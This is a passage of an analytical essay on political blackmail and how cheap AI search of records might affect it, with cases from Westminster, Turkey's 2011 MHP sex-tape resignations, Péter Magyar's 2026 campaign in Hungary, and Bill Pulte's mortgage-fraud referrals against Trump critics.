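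Anyone at Westminster deciding whether to report a threat now has to consider whether the police will keep their details confidential. In November 2024 a Metropolitan Police detective emailed all 18 alleged victims in this case about a change to the suspect's bail date and left their names and addresses visible to one another. One of them told the BBC that it would make them think twice about reporting anything to the Met again. Another resented having to weigh the damage to their reputation after coming forward as asked. In August 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, reprimanded the force and issued an enforcement notice, partly over that email. Police Professional's *ICO orders MPS to improve data protection after serious disclosure breaches* describes another of the breaches, in which an officer's documents gave an alleged stalker the victim's new address.

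#### Amnesty for blackmailed officials

Secrecy does little to help an official whose secret is a crime, because the police can't agree to ignore a bribe. David Brin, an American science-fiction writer who has long argued for greater openness in public life, has proposed an amnesty for blackmailed officials who come forward. His proposal resembles the immunity that McMillan and Zoido suggested for insiders in corrupt networks, but it would protect the people under threat.

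An amnesty removes only the legal part of the harm. If exposure would do an official 100 units of harm, and 80 of those would come from prosecution for a bribe, an amnesty leaves 20, and the official may well come forward. If the secret is an affair or a photo, it leaves all 100. Wragg's photo was not illegal, so an amnesty would not have helped him.

A promise not to prosecute acts done under threat could help people who have already obeyed, because it would weaken the extra hold that a first act of obedience gives the blackmailer. But it would not make their colleagues forgive them. One former MP who thought Wragg had passed on his number complained months later that nobody he knew of had received an apology.

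An official who expects a bribery charge could invent a blackmailer to get an amnesty, just as captured spies had reason to plead coercion. A government could reduce this risk by demanding evidence of the threat and refusing anyone already under investigation, but a careful blackmailer makes threats by voice, leaving the target with no evidence. Some secrets also involve crimes with victims. It would be hard to defend letting a minister off an assault because someone had used it for blackmail, so an amnesty would probably have to exclude the crimes that officials are most desperate to hide.

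Competition authorities encourage companies that fix prices to report quickly by offering immunity only to the first. This works on conspirators who know one another and fear that another will report first. Blackmailed officials mostly don't know about one another, and the same offer would discourage the second report, which lets investigators connect the cases.

An amnesty would also gather the secrets of many officials in one government office. Somebody would have to read the confessions, decide which threats were genuine and store the results, and a president or prime minister might want to see what the opposition had confessed. Officials who feared that would not come forward, perhaps rightly. A judge or an independent commission could hold the confessions more safely than a ministry, but the files would still be worth more to a hacker than any one member's mailbox.

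## Sex tapes in Turkey in 2011 and Hungary in 2026

A politician who doesn't want to report a threat confidentially can defy the blackmailer in public. Devlet Bahçeli, the leader of Turkey's far-right Nationalist Movement Party (MHP), did this in 2011, when anonymous publishers with secret videos of his colleagues told him to resign. He refused and lost ten senior colleagues, but kept his party in parliament. In February 2026 Péter Magyar, who led Hungary's main opposition party, told voters that he expected his opponents to release a secret recording of him having sex. He won the election two months later, and no recording has appeared.

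### Ten resignations in Turkey

The governing AK Party (AKP) of Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was sure to win the Turkish election of 12 June 2011, but it wanted enough seats to write a new constitution. It needed 367 of the 550 seats to pass one alone, or 330 to put one to a referendum. A party with less than 10% of the national vote got no seats, and polls put the MHP at 12% or 13%. Jenkins (2011) argues in *Above the Threshold, Below the Belt* that the AKP's best hope of a large enough majority was to push the MHP below 10%.

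The parties had to submit their candidate lists by 25 April. On 27 April a group calling itself Different Nationalism posted secretly filmed videos of two members of the MHP's national executive in extramarital encounters. Both men resigned and gave up their candidacies. The group posted videos of two more candidates on 7 May, and they resigned too.

On 13 May the group claimed to have videos of six more executive members and threatened to name them unless Bahçeli stepped down by 10 a.m. on 18 May. He refused, and the group named the six that day. He refused again, and on 21 May it began posting the videos. All six resigned. The MHP had seven of its 16 executive members and 540 of its 550 candidates left for the last three weeks of the campaign.

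The MHP won 13.0% of the vote and 53 seats, compared with 14.3% and 71 seats in 2007. The AKP won 327 seats. If the MHP had missed the threshold, other parties would have shared its 53 seats, and the AKP would have needed only three of them to call a referendum on a constitution and 40 to pass one without a referendum.

According to Jenkins, the filming required someone to find out which politicians were having affairs, follow them to hotels and private homes, break in to hide motion-sensitive cameras, and apparently break in again to remove them. A model reading stolen messages could have found the affairs and perhaps the hotel bookings, but it could not have hidden the cameras.

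### Why Bahçeli had little reason to obey

Because the publishers had already exposed four men, their threat to expose six more was credible. But Bahçeli had no reason to believe they would stop if he resigned.

The publishers said they were nationalists who wanted to rid the party of immoral leaders. Jenkins doubts this, because some of the videos were many months old and the group waited until two days after the deadline for candidate lists. If they wanted to ruin the party, they stood to gain from releasing the videos whether or not Bahçeli resigned, and his resignation would have weakened the party further. The chances of exposure after refusing (p in the earlier formula) and after obeying (q) were both close to 1, so resigning would have gained him very little.

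The secrets also belonged to other people. Bahçeli made the decision and risked his party's election result, but the six men risked their marriages and careers. A leader threatened with colleagues' secrets may be willing to let the colleagues suffer.

Exposure was much more effective than the threat. It removed all ten men from the election, and a year earlier it had removed the leader of a larger party. Deniz Baykal of the Republican People's Party (CHP) resigned in 2010 after a video appeared online showing him in a bedroom with a woman from his party who was not his wife. Baykal thought about standing again and had the support of the party's central executive, but too few local party chairs backed him, and Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu took over unopposed. The CHP's share of the vote then rose from 20.9% in 2007 to 26.0% in 2011. Many things changed in those four years, but losing a leader to a sex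 tape clearly didn't ruin the party.

### Voters who blamed the government

On the day the six resigned, Daily Sabah's *Six members resign from MHP* (2011) reported that nobody knew who was behind the website. Bahçeli suspected followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher then thought to be close to the government, according to The National, while some commentators suspected dissidents inside the MHP. Jenkins found no evidence that Erdoğan or other AKP leaders were directly involved, but thought it hard to avoid concluding that government supporters were running the campaign. Only the national intelligence service and the police intelligence branch were known to have the means, and the police were making little effort to find the culprits.

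Many MHP supporters decided who was behind the videos without waiting for proof. Erdoğan was using the videos in his speeches as evidence of the party's immorality, and one supporter quoted in Reuters' *Top members of far-right party resign over a sex video scandal* (2011) took this as a sign that people linked to the ruling party had released them. Another blamed the CIA and Mossad. Ümit Özdağ, an MHP candidate, said he was disappointed in his colleagues at first, but that voters' anger at the people who filmed them had changed the mood. Jenkins reports that Bahçeli's refusal won him respect even among people who disliked his party.

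It is hard to tell how much this backlash helped the MHP. Its vote fell by 1.3 percentage points from the previous election, so the videos may have lost the party a few votes overall, or may have won it as many as they lost. The pollster Adil Gür told Reuters that some voters had changed their minds because they feared the MHP would miss the 10% threshold and wanted to keep it in parliament. Without that threshold, opponents of Erdoğan would have had less reason to vote for a party they disliked.

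A backlash also requires the public to know about the threat. If Different Nationalism had written privately to the six men and asked each for one vote in parliament, nobody would have rallied to them.

### A photograph of a bed

Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, started looking for something to use against Péter Magyar in April 2024, soon after he turned against the government. Direkt36's *We were deceiving ourselves*, an investigation based on nearly twenty anonymous sources, describes a team of 15 to 20 people at party headquarters who went through his public statements. The same team had helped Fidesz win the 2022 election. It had found an interview in which the opposition's candidate, Péter Márki-Zay, said he would send Ukraine even military aid if NATO decided to. Fidesz used this to claim that he would drag Hungary into the war.

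The team had two to three times as much work with Magyar as with Márki-Zay, because Magyar's speeches often went on for hours. By early 2025 the team had found nothing usable, and its head told his superiors so.

An AI model could have read the transcripts in minutes, but the team seems to have failed because there was nothing in them to find. Politicians choose what to say in public, so we can infer little from this failure about what a search of Magyar's private messages would have turned up. But it does show that even a party with money, staff and control of the state can lack compromising material on the person it most wants to damage. Such a party would have an obvious use for cheap searches of stolen mail. People linked to Fidesz may have offered large sums for compromising information about Magyar, according to Index's *Megjelent a Magyar Péter által beharangozott 444-cikk a radnaimark.hu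 ügyéről* (2026).

On 10 February 2026, two months before the election, a website appeared under the name of Márk Radnai, the vice-president of Magyar's Tisza party. It showed a black-and-white picture of an empty bed, the date 3 August 2024 and the words "coming soon". Radnai said the site wasn't his.

Two days later Magyar posted a video about it. He suspected that Fidesz was about to release a recording of him and his then girlfriend, made "with secret service equipment and possibly faked" (Zsiros, *Hungary's Péter Magyar calls out 'Russian-style' sex tape threat*). He pointed out that he was a 45-year-old man with an adult partner. He went to the police the same day and claimed that the woman had lured him to the flat (Euronews, *Hungarian opposition leader Péter Magyar files police report*, 2026). He also thought the timing was meant to distract from a report that the government had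 known about toxic exposure at a Samsung battery plant (Telex, *Péter Magyar accuses Fidesz of Russian-style smear campaign*, 2026).

Fidesz denied any part in distributing the photograph. Pro-government media hinted at an orgy, then at drugs, and sometimes at both. Magyar said that he had seen drugs in the flat but had not touched them, and that anyone with a recording should publish it uncut.

*Radnaimark.hu* (Bábel, 2026), an investigation for the news site 444, reconstructed the affair from witness statements in police inquiries, interviews, documents and photographs, and found that nothing of substance ever appeared on radnaimark.hu. 444 also concluded that a man linked to Gábor Kubatov, Fidesz's party director, probably took the picture of the bed more than a year after Magyar's visit, according to RTL's *Kubatov Gábor embere készíthette a Magyar Péter elleni lejáratófotót a 444 szerint*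 (2026). Fidesz denies that Kubatov was involved. *Megtelt tartalommal a radnaimark.hu* (Székely, 2026) reported that by June the site was being used for a sarcastic video somebody had made from the picture.

If 444 is right about the photograph, there was probably no recording, since anyone who had one could have used a frame from it. The threat would then have been a bluff that required only a web address and a picture of a bed. It also had no known demand, so it was closer to intimidation than to blackmail. Magyar told the country about a night even though the people behind the website may not have been able to prove anything about it.

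Magyar had good reason to take the threat seriously, though. In November 2024 someone posted clips of private conversations that the same former girlfriend had secretly recorded, according to Direkt36's *Planting a spy pen might have been part of the covert operation*. He called those clips manipulated and was visibly angry with the independent press for reporting them, but in 2026 he spoke before anything came out.

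### Did speaking first help Magyar?

On 12 April 2026 Tisza won 55.8% of the domestic list vote and 141 of the 199 seats, ending 16 years of Fidesz government. Fidesz and its ally won 36.3% and 52 seats. Political Capital, a Hungarian research institute, lists "successful preemptive communication" among the reasons for Tisza's win. It argues that Magyar used inside information to warn voters of coming smears, which made the smears less believable and less upsetting when they arrived. It suggests that his warning about the alleged sex video may have discouraged some pro-government media from using the story fully.

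Research on persuasion gives this some support, because people warned about a manipulative message are often harder to persuade with it. But nobody measured the effect of Magyar's announcement. 444's findings also suggest a simpler explanation, that no video came out because nobody had one.

Magyar was already ahead, so the election result doesn't show whether responding to the website helped him. He might have done as well by ignoring it. In December 2025 a poll gave Tisza a 17-point lead among voters who were certain of their choice, and the final gap was 19.5 points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the affair did Magyar little harm.

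Tisza also had much larger advantages. Voters were worried about living standards, corruption and public services. Meta and Google had stopped carrying political ads in the European Union, and Fidesz and its allies had accounted for 87% of spending on those ads in Hungary. Leaks about the government's contacts with Moscow had damaged its claim to defend Hungarian sovereignty. Measuring what speaking first added would require a comparison with a similar candidate in a close race who kept quiet.

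### Which secrets a politician can confess

Pre-emptive disclosure gives an official under threat a third choice besides obeying and refusing in silence. Let s be the share of the harm H that remains if the official discloses the secret first. With D as the cost of obeying, the expected costs are

- disclosing: s × H
- refusing in silence: p × H
- obeying: q × H + D

Suppose H is 100, p is 0.6, q is 0.2 and the target loses 12 by meeting one demand. The expected loss is then 60 from refusing in silence and 32 from obeying once, so disclosure is the best choice only if s is below 0.32.

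| The official's situation | Assumed s | Cost of disclosing | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal affair, loyal party | 0.2 | 20 | Disclose |
| Legal affair, party that drops the official | 0.7 | 70 | Obey |
| Serious crime | 1.0 | 100 | Obey |

If the official expects four demands, obeying means a loss of 68, and the officials in the last two rows do better to refuse and stay silent. Disclosure still doesn't help them. If the threat is probably a bluff (p = 0.05), silence means a loss of 5 and is the best choice even for the official with a loyal party. Magyar may have been in that position without knowing it.

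The kind of secret matters most. Magyar was talking about consensual sex with a woman who was his girlfriend at the time. The MHP men were having affairs, in a party that relied on conservative voters in Anatolia, but a politician can still survive admitting an affair. An official who has taken a bribe or assaulted someone cannot limit the damage much by speaking first, because prosecutors can use the confession. It may even be better evidence than the blackmailer has, which would push s above 1. Magyar's own account fits this distinction, since he admitted the sex, which was legal, and denied taking the drugs.

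The value of s also depends on the party. Tisza had grown around Magyar in two years and could hardly have replaced him two months before an election. The MHP could lose ten candidates and still have 540. Baykal had to ask local chairs to take him back, and they could choose someone else. An ordinary member of parliament is in a weaker position than any party leader, because colleagues may find it easier to drop the member than to answer questions for weeks.

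Magyar could also reach voters without going through hostile media. His 50 most popular Facebook posts between mid-January and mid-March drew 4.8 million interactions, compared with 2.8 million for Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's. A provincial judge has no such audience and no party to offer a public defense.

A blackmail target risks less by speaking first if voters already suspect the blackmailer of dirty methods. Magyar could point to the earlier recordings. More evidence came in March, when the detective Bence Szabó spoke publicly about a covert operation against Tisza. In Direkt36's *Detective with inside knowledge of the operation against Tisza Party speaks up*, Szabó says his superiors did not let investigators follow up evidence about it. Szabó's account came too late to affect people's first reactions to the website, but it made Magyar's accusation more believable by the time they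 voted.

But voters tend to blame whoever stands to gain, and they can be wrong. A foreign intelligence service or a private group could threaten an opposition politician and let the government take the blame. A backlash against the wrong suspect would not deter the real blackmailer, who might even welcome it.

A blackmailer with material on many members can avoid those likely to report a threat. They can also pass over members who could survive the exposure of an affair and approach those who have committed crimes, who have the least to gain from going public.

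### Calling a true story false

Magyar prepared a second defence by saying the recording was "possibly faked". Hungarians had reason to find this plausible, since Fidesz had itself shared AI-generated videos of him saying things he never said. A party that has spent months publishing fake videos of an opponent will find it harder to convince people that a later video is real. In Political Capital's survey, 73% of social media users had come across manipulative AI content about politics during the campaign. Such content had misled more than a third of them, and another 52% were unsure whether it was real.

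The doubt that convincing fakes create can also help guilty politicians escape blame, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested for this effect in five experiments in 2021 and 2022 with over 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a true story about one of four former politicians making an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story false.

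One type of reply stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other accused the politician's opponents of making the story up. The table gives the change in support compared with no reply, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. In this kind of research, 0.2 counts as a medium effect.

| Reply | Written story, four experiments combined | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
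|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | +0.17 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| My opponents made this up | +0.21 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

False denials worked fairly reliably against text, but against video in only one case out of four. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read the written story and got no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false denial. The reply that stressed uncertainty also did better than an apology, though not clearly better than a plain denial. In one experiment, adding a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim eliminated the small gain.

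A newer experiment had a different result for video. *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports an experiment in which 182 people in Germany watched a real clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words, and were asked to imagine seeing it online with the claim that the speaker was drunk. Half then read a false statement that the clip was a deepfake, and half read an apology. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership 1.1 to 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale, and were more inclined to think the clip was manipulated.

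The two results may not conflict. Grohmann and colleagues compared the lie only with an apology, whereas the American video experiments compared it with silence. An apology for being drunk at work confirms that it happened, so some of the gap could come from the damage done by apologising. The German participants, most of them students, also had little reason to know or care about two state legislators in Texas and Connecticut. Still, they took part in early 2024, more than a year after the last American experiment, and people may have become more willing to doubt video as fakes improved.

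The results on text are discouraging for a blackmailer who relies on AI to read stolen mail, because messages are both the easiest material for AI to search and the easiest for a politician to disown. The publishers in Turkey hid cameras in hotel rooms, and their videos ended ten candidacies. Emails describing the same affairs might have ended fewer.

A blackmailer with a whole mailbox can make denial harder by releasing the surrounding messages, some of which other people can confirm from their own copies. The experiments tested embarrassing remarks, not affairs or bribes, and measured strangers' opinions a few minutes later. A small rise in public support does little to help an official who fears a spouse or a prosecutor, because a spouse may know where the official was that night and a prosecutor can get the phone records. If a false denial fails, the official must explain a proven lie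 as well as the original secret.

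## The search of American officials' mortgage records, 2025 to 2026

A government that wants to damage its critics may be able to use records it already holds instead of spying on them. In 2025 Bill Pulte, the head of an American housing regulator, accused four people of mortgage fraud and referred them to the Justice Department. Three were Democratic politicians who had clashed with President Donald Trump. The fourth, Lisa Cook, was a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, and Trump was trying to remove her. As of late 2026, no court was known to have convicted any of the four, and Cook was still in her post.

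Trump had appointed Pulte in March 2025 to run the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These two companies buy home loans from lenders, so they hold files on millions of borrowers. Pulte also chaired both companies' boards.

### The four accusations

American lenders often charge less interest on a loan for the borrower's main home, or primary residence, than on one for a second home. Someone who deliberately calls a holiday flat a primary residence to get the lower rate commits fraud. But people also make mistakes on forms, and you can't tell from the form alone whether a false entry was deliberate.

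Pulte's first target was Letitia James, New York's attorney general, who had sued Trump for fraud. He referred her on 14 April 2025, claiming that the residence status she gave on loan documents might be fraudulent. The referral leaked to the New York Post the next day, according to Inman's *Pulte's Role In Mortgage Fraud Indictment Under Scrutiny* (2025). He also accused Adam Schiff, a senator from California, of mortgage fraud.

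In August Pulte accused Cook over loans that predated her time at the Fed. She had signed a mortgage agreement that listed a house in Ann Arbor, Michigan, as her primary residence, and later signed another that listed a flat in Atlanta the same way. About fourteen months after signing the second, she advertised the flat for rent, though she never reported any rental income. Her lawyer Abbe Lowell replied in *Response by Governor Lisa D. Cook to August 5, 2026, Notice* (2026) that she had never committed intentional wrongdoing. He attached a declaration from a law professor who found no sign that Cook had benefited from the classification. Her lawyers have called the classification an "inadvertent error" and noted that she described one of the properties as a vacation home in other documents.

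In November, Pulte accused the last of the four, California congressman Eric Swalwell, of mortgage and tax fraud. The mortgage claim was that Swalwell had listed his Washington home as his primary residence. Inman's *Pulte Refers A Fourth Dem For Alleged Mortgage Fraud* (2025) reports that all four denied wrongdoing.

Pulte's stated reason was that housing was too expensive for the country to "subsidize housing for fraudsters". But according to Fortune (2025), he ignored a similar case on his own side, that of Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and a friend of Trump's. Paxton had taken out mortgages on three properties and called each one his primary residence.

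### How did Pulte find them?

Pulte suggested that he had found Cook through a general search. Days after referring her, he said on television that Fannie Mae had brought in Palantir, a data-analysis company, to look for fraud across its loans, according to Bloomberg's *Pulte Says Cook Allegation Part of Wide Mortgage-Fraud Crackdown* (2025). He did not say that Palantir's software had flagged her, and it isn't established that the software played any part in the four cases. Two weeks later he refused to say where he got his "tip" about her, according to a CNBC report cited in a letter from the Senate Banking Committee.

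Other accounts suggest that somebody looked up particular people. The Daily Beast's *Fired Watchdogs Probed How Donald Trump Goon Bill Pulte Got Hold of*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Fannie Mae's ethics staff were examining complaints that Pulte and his team had broken internal rules to get data on James and others. The staff wanted to know who had told employees to open the records. The FHFA said that the Journal's anonymous sources had made up their claims. Swalwell sued Pulte in November 2025, alleging that he had searched the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac databases for material on prominent Democrats (Fortune, 2025).

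How much AI could add depends on whether the search started with named officials or covered every loan in the country. A clerk could look up four named people in an afternoon, so AI would add almost nothing to that search. Comparing every loan for conflicting claims about primary residences would need software.

Even then, somebody would have had to choose whom to accuse. If a neutral search had flagged equal numbers of Trump's allies and opponents, four names picked at random would all be opponents only about 6% of the time (0.5^4). Paxton's mortgages show that there were allies to flag. So somebody probably selected the targets by their politics, either before or after the search.

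The allegations against James also kept changing. Prosecutors charged her over a property that Pulte's referral had not mentioned. In March 2026 Pulte made two new referrals, this time claiming she had submitted fraudulent home insurance applications, according to NOTUS's *Top Trump Housing Official Tries, Again, to Bring a Criminal Case*. An accuser with a chosen target can keep looking when the first allegation fails, and cheap AI search would make each new attempt easier.

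### Grand juries and courts

James's lawyers say investigators at Fannie Mae and prosecutors at the Justice Department doubted Pulte's claims. In September 2025 Trump appointed Lindsey Halligan, his former personal lawyer, as the top federal prosecutor in eastern Virginia. In October Halligan obtained an indictment charging James with bank fraud and making false statements to a bank.

A judge dismissed the indictment because the government had appointed Halligan improperly. Prosecutors then asked grand juries, the citizen panels that decide whether a federal case can go ahead, to charge James again. The grand juries refused twice, according to Bloomberg's *Pulte Makes New Fraud Allegations Against New York AG James*. Grand juries usually hear only the prosecution's side and rarely refuse, so two refusals suggest that the case was weak. The dismissal is weaker evidence, because it concerned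 Halligan's appointment rather than James's conduct.

The government appealed the dismissal. At the appeals court hearing, two of the three judges seemed to agree that the improper appointment had invalidated the case, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

Cook has never faced criminal charges, but Trump tried to fire her in August 2025. The law lets a president remove a Fed governor only "for cause", and no president had tried to remove one before. Her 14-year term runs until 2038.

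On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Cook could stay in office because Trump had not given her enough notice or a chance to respond, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government's arguments would in effect turn her protection into "at-will employment". Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, said the law did not require notice or a hearing, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. If one justice in the majority had sided with Thomas, presidents would have had much more freedom to remove a central banker over an unproven accusation.

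The justices did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, or whether her conduct would count as cause. They noted that Trump could try again if he gave her proper notice and a chance to answer. His staff sent her a new notice on 5 August. In October he set up a "committee of inquiry" to question her at the White House, as Christopher Rugaber (2026) reports in *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*.

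The committee's three members all work in Trump's administration, and one is his chief economic adviser. In November, Cook refused to attend the committee's hearing, which is due on 14 December, and her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made. Officials had warned her that the committee might hold her absence against her, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). By then, lawyers for both sides had asked a judge to pause her lawsuit, as Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) reports.

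| Person | Criminal case | Other proceedings |
|---|---|---|
| James | Judge dismissed the indictment; grand juries twice refused new charges; appeal pending | New insurance referrals, March 2026 |
| Schiff | No charge known | Justice Department examined whether Pulte improperly shared information about the investigation |
| Cook | No charge | White House hearing due 14 December 2026 |
| Swalwell | No charge known | Sued Pulte, November 2025 |

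### Who investigates the search?

The inquiries into Pulte's conduct have moved more slowly than his accusations, and some of the investigators have lost their jobs. Holden Walter-Warner (2026) reports in *Bill Pulte makes another run at charges for Letitia James* that Fannie Mae fired or pressed out dozens of its ethics and investigations staff, including the chief ethics officer, after their units looked into how Pulte got the records. Briefly's *Senate Democrats seek GAO probe of FHFA Director Pulte* reports that the administration asked the FHFA's acting inspector general to step down after he sent prosecutors a report on the matter.

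The timing of the departures looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove why each person left. The departures do show a weakness in auditing as a protection against misuse. Large databases usually record who opened which file, so an auditor can often reconstruct a search, but the auditor may work for the person who ordered it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, answers to neither Pulte nor Trump. It accepted a request from eight Democratic senators to investigate Pulte and said it would start in April 2026, according to National Mortgage News' *GAO to investigate FHFA's Pulte over mortgage fraud claims*. The GAO does not appear to have published any findings. A grand jury was also reportedly looking at matters involving Pulte in late 2025, according to Axios' *Trump ally Pulte under investigation by congressional watchdog* (2025).

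None of this visibly reduced Pulte's power. In June 2026 his agency asked Congress for wider powers to enforce the law and refer cases, as Bonnie Sinnock (2026) reports in *FHFA requests power to pursue fraud more directly*. By July he was also the acting head of national intelligence, according to National Mortgage News' *Warren and Schumer warn spy chief Pulte on housing regulator role* (2026). For a time he oversaw both the mortgage regulator and the intelligence agencies, though nothing suggests he searched intelligence files for material on officials.

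### Pressure without a secret

A blackmailer offers silence in return for obedience. Pulte could no longer offer silence once he had accused somebody publicly, and nobody is known to have offered any of the four a private deal. The pressure on them came from what might follow the accusations, such as legal bills, a trial or the loss of a job.

Only a government can apply this kind of pressure at will, because it can start a case and drop it again. Let C be the cost of fighting the accusation, t the chance that the case succeeds, and H the harm to the official if it does. If the government would drop the matter in return for an act that costs the official D, obeying pays when

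C + t × H > D

Suppose H is 100 and C is 10. A case has to get past a prosecutor, a grand jury and a court, and each lets through half of what reaches it, so t is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. An official who refuses then loses 22.5 on average. If the president installs a prosecutor who will bring any case he wants, t doubles to 0.25 and the average loss rises to 35.

Grand juries and courts can reduce t towards zero, but the official still loses C. An official who refuses would then lose 10, which is enough to make them accept a demand that loses them only 5, such as not asking an awkward question in a hearing. These checks therefore protect officials better against large demands than small ones.

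Open accusation also avoids the follow-through problem, because a government that brings a case gains publicity and may get rid of an opponent. Cook's seat is valuable in itself, since she is one of seven Federal Reserve governors and one of the 12 people who vote on interest rates. If Trump removes her, he can nominate a successor who votes as he prefers without being threatened.

### Did anyone give way?

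The accused officials don't seem to have given way. James remained a frequent opponent of the administration, and Swalwell went to court. Cook said after the Supreme Court's ruling that Trump had tried to remove her because she "refused to bow to political pressure" on interest rates, according to Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook*.

The Fed as a whole did not give Trump the rate cut he had demanded either. In September 2026 it raised its main interest rate, under a chairman Trump had chosen that year. The previous chairman, Jerome Powell, had faced a Justice Department investigation over his testimony about a building renovation. A judge threw out the subpoenas and the department later dropped the case, as Rugaber (2026) reports in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*. Still, the 12 people who vote on rates do so for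 many reasons, so some of them may have felt the pressure even though the Fed raised rates.

The effect on officials whom nobody accused is much harder to know. A member of Congress who stays quiet because of an old mortgage form looks the same as one who has nothing to say. The remaining staff at Fannie Mae may well have learned from the departures there not to ask about searches, although none of them is known to have said so.

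The best evidence of pressure on someone outside the four cases concerns Todd Blanche, then the second most senior official at the Justice Department. *Bill Pulte Scrutinized Mortgages of Todd Blanche* (Taegan Goddard, 2026) quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that Pulte examined Blanche's mortgages while the two were arguing over the mortgage investigations. Some officials thought Pulte wanted material on Blanche and others so he could make them pursue the investigations faster.

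Pulte denies this through his lawyer. If it is true, it is closer to blackmail than anything known about the four public cases, because the aim was to influence an official who would stay in office. But there is no report that Pulte made a threat, and he seems to have had little to threaten Blanche with. Blanche had one mortgage of his own and had cosigned a home loan for his son, according to Talking Points Memo's *LOL*. Blanche later became attorney general.

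The government eventually indicted James, but Trump had put Halligan in charge of the office that brought the charges, so the case could go ahead whatever Blanche thought of it. The indictment therefore doesn't show that the search persuaded Blanche.

### Why nobody can sell a secret that others can find

If Pulte had privately offered Cook his silence in return for a vote on interest rates, she would have had good reason to refuse. American counties keep mortgage documents in land records that the public can usually inspect, so a reporter could have found the two "primary" homes without Fannie Mae's help.

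Reporters searched such records. In September 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that three members of Trump's cabinet had multiple mortgages of the kind he was attacking his opponents over. Black Enterprise's *Bill Pulte Probes Trump Foes Over Mortgage Fraud* reported similar allegations about Pulte's parents. By August 2026 Cook's lawyers could say that Trump and a third of his cabinet had reportedly done the same thing as Cook.

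The earlier formula, in which obeying pays if (p − q) × H > D, shows what this does to blackmail. Let v be the chance that the blackmailer publishes after a refusal, and w the chance that the blackmailer publishes after the target obeys. Suppose m other people are searching too, and each independently has a chance c of finding the secret and publishing it. The chance that none of them does is (1 − c)^m, so

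p − q = (v − w) × (1 − c)^m

If v is 0.6, w is 0.2 and H is 100, obeying prevents 40 units of expected harm when nobody else is searching for the secret. One demand still harms the target by 12 units. The table shows what happens when each of the other searchers has a 10% chance of revealing the secret.

| Other searchers (m) | Chance that none reveals the secret | Expected harm that obeying prevents | Better choice |
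|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40 | Obey |
| 5 | 59% | 24 | Obey |
| 11 | 31% | 12.6 | Obey, barely |
| 12 | 28% | 11.3 | Refuse |
| 20 | 12% | 4.9 | Refuse |

So a dozen searchers are enough to make the blackmailer's silence worth less than its price, even if most of them find nothing. Cheap AI adds searchers, because it lets a local newspaper or a rival candidate examine records that only a large organisation could have worked through before. It also raises c for each searcher. Cheaper searching therefore helps a blackmailer find secrets but makes them worth less as blackmail, at least when they are in records that many people can get.

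The formula assumes that people who find a secret publish it, but a second blackmailer would keep it hidden and make their own demand. The target would have to satisfy two people, and neither could promise the other's silence, which is another reason to refuse both.

### Getting the advantage back

People with access to confidential records can still find secrets that a newspaper can't. County records may show what a borrower signed, but the lender's file can also hold the application, proof of income and letters about how the borrower meant to use the property. Anyone who can read that file can also see innocent explanations, such as the documents in which Cook called a property a vacation home, and so avoid threatening someone over a mistake. Tax, medical and phone records would give a government a similar advantage over journalists.

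A better model can help a blackmailer even when everyone has the same records, because it can link facts that weaker models miss. That lead may not last, since models that anyone can download have trailed the best ones by months rather than years. The blackmailer can then offer only to delay a secret's exposure, but an official who faces an election in eight weeks may agree to vote as the blackmailer wants in return for that delay.

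Whoever controls prosecution can threaten officials even with information that is already public. Paxton's three primary residences were public knowledge, and Pulte did nothing about them, while James faced an indictment. Paperwork that is a minor embarrassment for one official can put another with similar paperwork at risk of prison if prosecutors pursue the case. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that rival groups with equally good AI would keep one another in check. In this case, the president's critics could search mortgage records about as well as his allies could, but they had no hope that the Justice Department would act if they referred his cabinet to a grand jury.

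Their searches still gave the accused evidence of double standards, which a defence lawyer can put before a judge. But the searches did not deter Trump, who set up the committee on Cook more than a year after ProPublica's report.

A government can't promise its target complete safety either. Federal prosecutors have ten years to bring a charge of bank fraud, so a later administration could reopen a case that this one dropped. It could also investigate the people who ordered the searches. Swalwell warned Pulte in 2025 that he would have to answer for his actions after the midterm elections. An official in Pulte's position has to weigh that risk, which grows as the president's term nears its end.

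## Mass exposure in the British expenses scandal and the Epstein files

If AI made secrets so easy to find that hundreds came out at once, scandal might become ordinary and blackmail might stop working. Two mass exposures help test this idea. In 2009 a British newspaper began publishing details of MPs' expense claims, and in 2025 and 2026 the US government released millions of pages about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and the people he knew. Many people lost their positions both times, but mostly because they resigned or their party or employer wanted them gone, rather than because voters removed them.

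### Duck houses and second homes

British MPs could claim an allowance for a second home because most had to live partly in London and partly in their constituency. The public had known since 2004 how much each MP claimed, but not what they spent it on. Someone working for a government contractor sold the detailed records to the Daily Telegraph for £110,000, and the paper began publishing them in May 2009.

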